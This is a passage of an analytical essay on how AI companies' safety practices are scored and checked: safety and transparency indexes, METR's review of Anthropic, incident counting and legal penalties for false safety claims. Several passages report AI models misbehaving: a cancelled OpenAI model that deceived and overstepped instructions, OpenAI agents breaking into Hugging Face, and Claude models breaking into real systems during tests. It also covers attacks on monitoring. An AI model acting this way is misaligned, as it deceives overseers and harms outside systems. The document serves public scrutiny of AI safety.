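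The gap between a D and a D+ is small, though. If three reviewers graded the domain and one had given Google DeepMind a C instead of a D, its average would have risen by a third of a point, enough for a D+. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI is better prepared than Google DeepMind, but stronger evidence that the reviewers thought dozens of papers were no substitute for a plan. The reviewers also saw the paper counts before grading, so the grades aren't an independent test of whether publishing research makes a company safer.

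### What the index leaves out

None of the 37 indicators counts internal tools or hours of staff training. The closest measure is in a smaller scorecard inside the index, where the institute rated whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. One criterion is that a company regularly trains all employees to use the whistleblowing system, gives managers and investigators special training, and ideally measures the effect.

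Meta scored 10 for training, and the other eight companies scored 0. Yet the reviewers marked Meta down on whistleblowing because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta's employees may learn more from her case than from the training about what could happen if they criticize the company.

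A zero in this smaller scorecard can mean that a company has no such training or that the institute found no information about it. Z.ai, for example, skipped the survey's whistleblowing questions and scored 0 on all 29 points.

The index also leaves out Amazon. The reviewers criticised all nine companies it covers for not running human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. Amazon ran a trial of this kind on Nova 2.0 Lite. If the index had included Amazon, the reviewers could have given it credit for that trial, but not for its 70 tools alone.

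### Companies that answer do better

The five companies that answered the survey ranked above the four that didn't. Z.ai, which answered, finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh.

The survey probably accounts for some of the gap, because a company that answers gives the reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have. In the whistleblowing scorecard, Google averaged 5.6 based on its survey answers, although it does not publish its policy. OpenAI, which does, averaged 5.4. But companies with better safety programmes may also be more willing to answer questions about them, and xAI had more serious problems, including reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of children.

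The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. For instance, Google DeepMind answered in the survey that it had fully implemented its safety framework, while the evidence sheet for the reviewers listed the work as still in progress. The sheet seems to misstate the company's answer, but correcting it would not establish whether the answer was true.

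In another apparent mistake, the published survey lists an answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro under OpenAI's name as well as Google's. Companies could catch errors like these if they saw a draft, but the institute's method doesn't include showing them one.

### Checking a promise

Some promises are easy to check from public documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks. Seven of the nine companies in the index have signed up. Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published a framework, while Z.ai and Mistral have not.

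Even here, the grades depended on judgement. The institute reserves an F for companies with no credible framework. Mistral got an F, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, although Alibaba Cloud had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. The reviewers gave both companies some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

Counting frameworks would also miss a more important change. According to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause if its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. The 2026 version still counts as one framework, but it makes any delay depend partly on whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

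Anthropic defends the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so strict measures that one company follows regardless of its rivals could be counterproductive. It says a pause would do little good if a less careful company took the lead. The new policy gives the public less assurance about what Anthropic will do, though this argument may be a good reason for the change. One reviewer thought the change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

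### One hundred questions about disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. It used 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover what went into a model, such as data, computing power and energy. Thirty cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

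Seven companies, including Amazon and Google, wrote reports addressing every indicator. For the other six, the researchers searched public sources and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Two researchers then scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. The Future of Life Institute does not report how often its reviewers agreed.

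| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, with full marks on the 34 indicators about what went into its model. The average company earned 27 per cent of the points on those indicators, compared with 46 per cent for the model itself and 49 per cent for its use. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

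Amazon was in the middle group, whose scores ranged from 26 to 46. Its score was two points lower than in 2024 but well above its 2023 score of 12, which is still the lowest in any edition. Between October 2023 and May 2024, its score rose by at least 16 points on the same 100 indicators. A change of method is a better explanation for this rise than greater care, because 2024 was the first year companies could submit their own reports, and Amazon is unlikely to have become that much more careful in seven months.

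### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress made in 2024 has been lost. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

But the researchers also rewrote most of the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same; 55 were new, and 36 were revised, split or merged versions of old ones. Many became stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for a clear but incomplete description of what its model could do. Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same description in both years could lose the point without becoming less open.

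Other indicators became easier to meet. Companies now have to name only their five largest sources of a given kind of data. If they lack a piece of information, they can also get a point by saying so and naming the company that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy training used.

The companies graded also changed, and fewer submitted their own reports. All 14 did in the 2024 edition, compared with seven of the 13 in 2025. Mistral, which submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, lost 37 points. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI submitted reports in both years. Amazon lost 2 points, Google 6, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. A missing report therefore can't explain Meta's and OpenAI's losses, although the new indicators may explain part of them.

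A fairer test would compare the same companies on the nine unchanged indicators. That is a small set, but lower scores on it would be hard to attribute to the new method.

### What a transparency point is worth

The transparency index measures disclosure, so a company can earn credit for disclosing that its model is dangerous. One indicator is whether the company tested its model's risks before release and published the results at the time. The researchers scored Amazon on Nova Premier, which directly answered 44 test prompts that experts thought it should definitely refuse. A company whose model refused all 44 could earn the same single point for publishing that result.

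Only about a quarter of the 100 indicators deal directly with risks, safeguards, monitoring and accountability. A company can also gain points by publishing its water use, its organisation chart and the cost of its model. This information is useful, but it is little help in judging whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. DeepSeek is in the middle group for transparency but received an F in the AI Safety Index, partly because it has not published a safety framework.

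The indicators do at least avoid one weakness of Amazon's tally, because a company can't raise its score by splitting one product into several tools. A filter such as Guardrails might earn Amazon a point for offering safeguards to outside developers, but a second filter of the same kind would earn nothing more.

Companies that put more work into preparing for the index score higher. Wan and colleagues sent every company its draft score, and the companies' replies raised the average by 9.71 points, about a quarter of the final average. This made the scores more accurate, because companies could point out disclosures that the researchers had missed. But a company with a good programme could score lower than it deserves if it has no staff free to reply.

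The results go out of date quickly. The researchers scored companies' flagship models as of May 2025 and published the results late that year. Amazon later scheduled Nova Premier for retirement. The AI Safety Index is more recent, but its evidence ends two months before Google reportedly decided to move its AI responsibility team out of DeepMind.

### The views of the judges

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, and some of its reviewers have strong views. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor on the panel, calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Another panellist, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. An expert who thinks systems more capable than people are decades away might treat the lack of a plan as a minor fault.

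Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are also open to criticism. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could run a careful safety programme and still oppose a ban.

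These two indicators probably had little effect on the overall grades. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would account for a thirtieth of the overall score. Z.ai, the only company whose chief executive had signed the statement, received a D for information sharing, while Anthropic, where no corporate leader had signed, received a B+.

The institute responds to the charge of bias by saying that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and left the grading to them. That protects the grades from the influence of the institute's staff, but not from the reviewers' own opinions. If the reviewers are equally harsh on every company, all the grades fall but the ranking stays the same. Anthropic's lead over xAI is therefore more reliable than the claim that every company deserves a C+ or worse.

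The transparency index has a different kind of potential conflict of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that they had finalised all the scores by then, that he did no further work on the project, and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Readers have to take the timing on trust, but the disclosure lets them check the published scores for signs of bias.

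### How companies respond

Companies gave the transparency researchers reasons for not taking part. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells mainly to businesses, but the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have a better case on outside testing. The Future of Life Institute treats payment from a developer as a limit on a tester's independence. Google DeepMind said in the survey that it pays testers fairly for their time and that the payment never depends on their conclusions. OpenAI said that it gives testers credits to use its models and does not regard these as a financial incentive, since the testers mainly spend them on the tests. Few organisations could afford to do good testing unpaid. But a tester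 who wants to be hired again has a reason to soften its criticism, even if its payment doesn't depend on its conclusions.

Scorecards change what companies publish. Between the first two editions of the transparency index, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal processes to prepare their reports. These changes improved transparency, but not necessarily safety.

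The pressure seems to have limits. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all finished in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The AI Safety Index could make better use of the pressure it puts on companies by adding one survey question: how many releases did the company delay or change in the past year because of a safety test, and which ones? The institute could not verify the answers, but a company that replied with names and dates would give journalists, customers and its own staff specific claims to dispute.

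## Reviews with inside access, release decisions and penalties for false claims

The Future of Life Institute could not compare companies' survey answers with their internal records. In 2026, METR, the nonprofit that reviewed some of Amazon's safety tests, was able to make that comparison at Anthropic.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports, and part of the 186-page August 2026 edition covers how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone can test for them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets an early-warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe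 the pace had doubled.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The team also read a private version of the Risk Report. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

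METR's access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR relied mainly on a score that combines many benchmarks, comparing how fast Anthropic's models improved on it before and after October 2025.

| Evidence | Pace, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
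|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Benchmark scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark scores, other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the range from the other analyses better reflects METR's overall uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and that the pace may differ for messier work.

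In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their jobs. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence. Without an outside reviewer, a company could have published the estimate of 12 and omitted the 1.9 figure.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The private version of the Risk Report was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall factor could plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate for that indicator, but it would also have been accurate for a factor of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

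In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the previous Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse. That criticism was about Anthropic's argument, whereas only someone with the private report could have found the 1.97 figure.

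On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The announcement was in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The review may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish that.

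### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's work. The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers speed up.

This reason is serious, because a description of what made Anthropic's research faster could help its rivals speed up too, which would worsen the problem METR was investigating. But a company could give the same reason for hiding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much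 more than would be ideal".

METR kept the right to say where redactions affected its conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

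Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses these ties. In the reviews that followed, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic, which is some evidence against the charge. METR also has other funding, having raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

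Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic chooses its reviewers. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would get "employee-like access" and named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators. More reviewers would help most if at least two saw the same evidence, because each could then say whether the other had interpreted it fairly.

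### The release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

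A costly decision is better evidence than a count because a careless company is less likely to make it. Suppose that 90 per cent of careful companies would publish a long list of tools, and so would 80 per cent of careless ones. A reader who began by thinking a company equally likely to be careful or careless should hardly react to the list. The chance that the company is careful rises from 50 per cent to

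90 ÷ (90 + 80) = 53%.

Now suppose that 30 per cent of careful companies would at some point cancel a major release over a failed safety test, but only 3 per cent of careless ones would. After a cancellation, the chance is

30 ÷ (30 + 3) = 91%.

These percentages are invented, and the 3 per cent may be too low for OpenAI's case. Even a careless company might cancel an assistant that deceives its users and ignores its instructions, because it is a bad product as well as dangerous. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was also under scrutiny because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Another scandal could have hurt OpenAI more than a delay. If 15 per cent of careless companies would have cancelled in the same position, the chance falls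 to 67 per cent, which is still far higher than a list of tools can justify.

OpenAI may also have given up less than it first appeared, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It had already accepted another delay that summer after the Hugging Face break-in, when it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security and monitoring.

The public learned of the cancellation from a Wall Street Journal report, which OpenAI then confirmed. Outsiders could not watch the tests or see the internal debate, so they had to take the company's word for what the pass mark was. To judge the decision, they would need the model's scores, the pass mark, and proof that OpenAI had set the mark before it saw the scores. They would also need GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same tests. If Astra had scored only slightly better, the pass mark might have been low, or OpenAI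 might have raised it between the two models.

A company may still use a model internally after cancelling its release. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. A record of how often the evaluation has done so would be useful, because staff may give a model access to valuable systems months before customers see it.

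### Twelve safety reports and a resignation

Five days after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned from the company. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Those reports would count as 12 outputs in a tally. Robinson thought AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

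Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken". He argued that the company's approach of looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted rigour closer to that of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports.

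Robinson's view deserves weight because he saw how the company prepared its launches and gave up his job before criticising it. It is still one person's judgement, and colleagues who disagree may have said nothing. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't contradict his criticism. OpenAI found the problem before customers could use the model, but only after building it and planning a launch date, and Robinson objects to relying on finding problems that late. The best reply would be evidence that OpenAI now finds such faults earlier, which a count of safety reports can't provide.

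### Why more incidents can be good news

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to a misconfiguration, which connected the models to the internet although testers had told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

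These are outcomes, and bad ones. Yet it would be a mistake to rank companies by how many they report. Here is an invented company that becomes safer and better at noticing trouble:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 40 | 20 |
| Share the company detected | 10% | 60% |
| Incidents reported | 4 | 12 |

Reported cases triple while actual cases halve. A journalist who saw only the last row would conclude the company had become more dangerous, and a rival that never checked its logs could report zero cases.

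Outsiders can estimate how many incidents were missed if two teams search the same records separately. Suppose the company's monitors find 12 incidents, outside reviewers find 10, and 6 are on both lists. The monitors caught 6 of the reviewers' 10, or 60 per cent, so their 12 are probably about 60 per cent of the total, which would be 20. The two teams found 16 between them, leaving about four that neither found. The true number would be higher if both teams tend to miss the same kinds of incident.

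Reviewers can also test the monitoring by attacking it. METR did this at Anthropic in March 2026 and, with an employee of Redwood Research, at OpenAI in October. Each exercise took three weeks and found new vulnerabilities. Readers can interpret a count of incidents better when they also know how easily the monitors miss them.

Anthropic's four incidents do not include one that UK government testers reported separately, so even this count needs a rule for what to include. But the company published details that hurt its reputation, including its own mistake in setting up the tests. It did the same in the August Risk Report, where it disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the report mildly reassuring for this reason, provided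 Anthropic was not leaving out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to reveal them all.

### Securities law and claims about AI

A company that gives false figures can also face legal penalties. US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has used it against several false claims about AI:

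- In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000. Delphia had claimed to use AI to analyse its clients' data when it had no such system.
- In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system. Presto claimed that the system removed the need for people to take orders, but people had to help with the vast majority of them. The SEC did not fine the company.
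- In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the true rate of automation was effectively zero and that workers overseas had done the job by hand.

In each case, investigators could compare a claim with what the product did. General claims are much safer for the company. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court held that an insurer's broad statements about integrity and compliance were too generic for investors to rely on. A court would probably treat "We are committed to responsible AI" the same way.

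A company takes even less legal risk by saying nothing about its safety reviews. The Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, though they can sue over a half-truth. A company takes a greater risk if it boasts of reviewing every model but conceals that it released several against the reviewers' advice.

Amazon's claim of "more than 70 offerings, tools, and mechanisms" would be very hard to challenge. An investigator would have to prove that the true number was 70 or lower, and Amazon has not published a definition of a tool. They would also have to show that investors cared about the number and, in a typical fraud case, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it. Microsoft's 99 per cent training completion rate would be easier to disprove, because training records could be checked, but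 few investors would sell their shares if the true rate were 93 per cent.

Anthropic's statement in its S-1 carries more legal risk. If the registration document for a company's share sale contains an important false statement, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. But Anthropic based its statement partly on what it expects from future models, and an expectation is harder to prove false than a measurement.

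### What California's SB 53 adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to safety claims even when no investor is involved. It prohibits developers of the largest AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and may not make such statements about whether they follow it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers.

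The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A false count of fairness tools or training hours would usually fall outside that definition. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the largest penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

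Enforcement could be difficult even for a numerical claim such as "Not yet by a factor of 2". The prohibition covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so a figure of 1.97 would not be a complete defence. But the attorney general would have to show that the difference between "not yet 2" and "roughly 2" mattered to catastrophic risk, even though METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic could also point to its genuine uncertainty about the figure.

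Some claims are much easier to test:

| Claim | What could prove it false |
|---|---|
| "We have more than 70 responsible-AI tools" | Very little, without a definition of a tool |
| "We take safety seriously" | Nothing specific |
| "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before releasing it" | Test records dated after the release |
| "We cancelled two releases last year because of failed safety tests" | Internal records showing another reason |
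| "We followed our safety framework for every launch" | One launch without a required test |

The enforceable claims are about what a company did, since it is harder for a court to decide whether a model is safe. A regulator can establish that a company skipped a test much more easily than that a test it ran was good enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make structured safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control.

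Penalties for false claims also give companies a reason to keep their claims vague. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring the larger developers to publish a framework and penalising them if they break it. These developers can still protect themselves by writing a weaker framework, for example by saying they "may" pause development where they once promised to.

The law deals better with redactions and incidents. A developer that redacts a document the law requires must describe the type of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow. It must also keep the original for five years. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the penalty is for failing to report, so keeping the count low gives a company no legal advantage. However, the definition of a critical incident is narrow, and most kinds require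 death or injury. Anthropic's four break-ins would probably not have qualified, so the public might never have heard of them if the company had not disclosed them.
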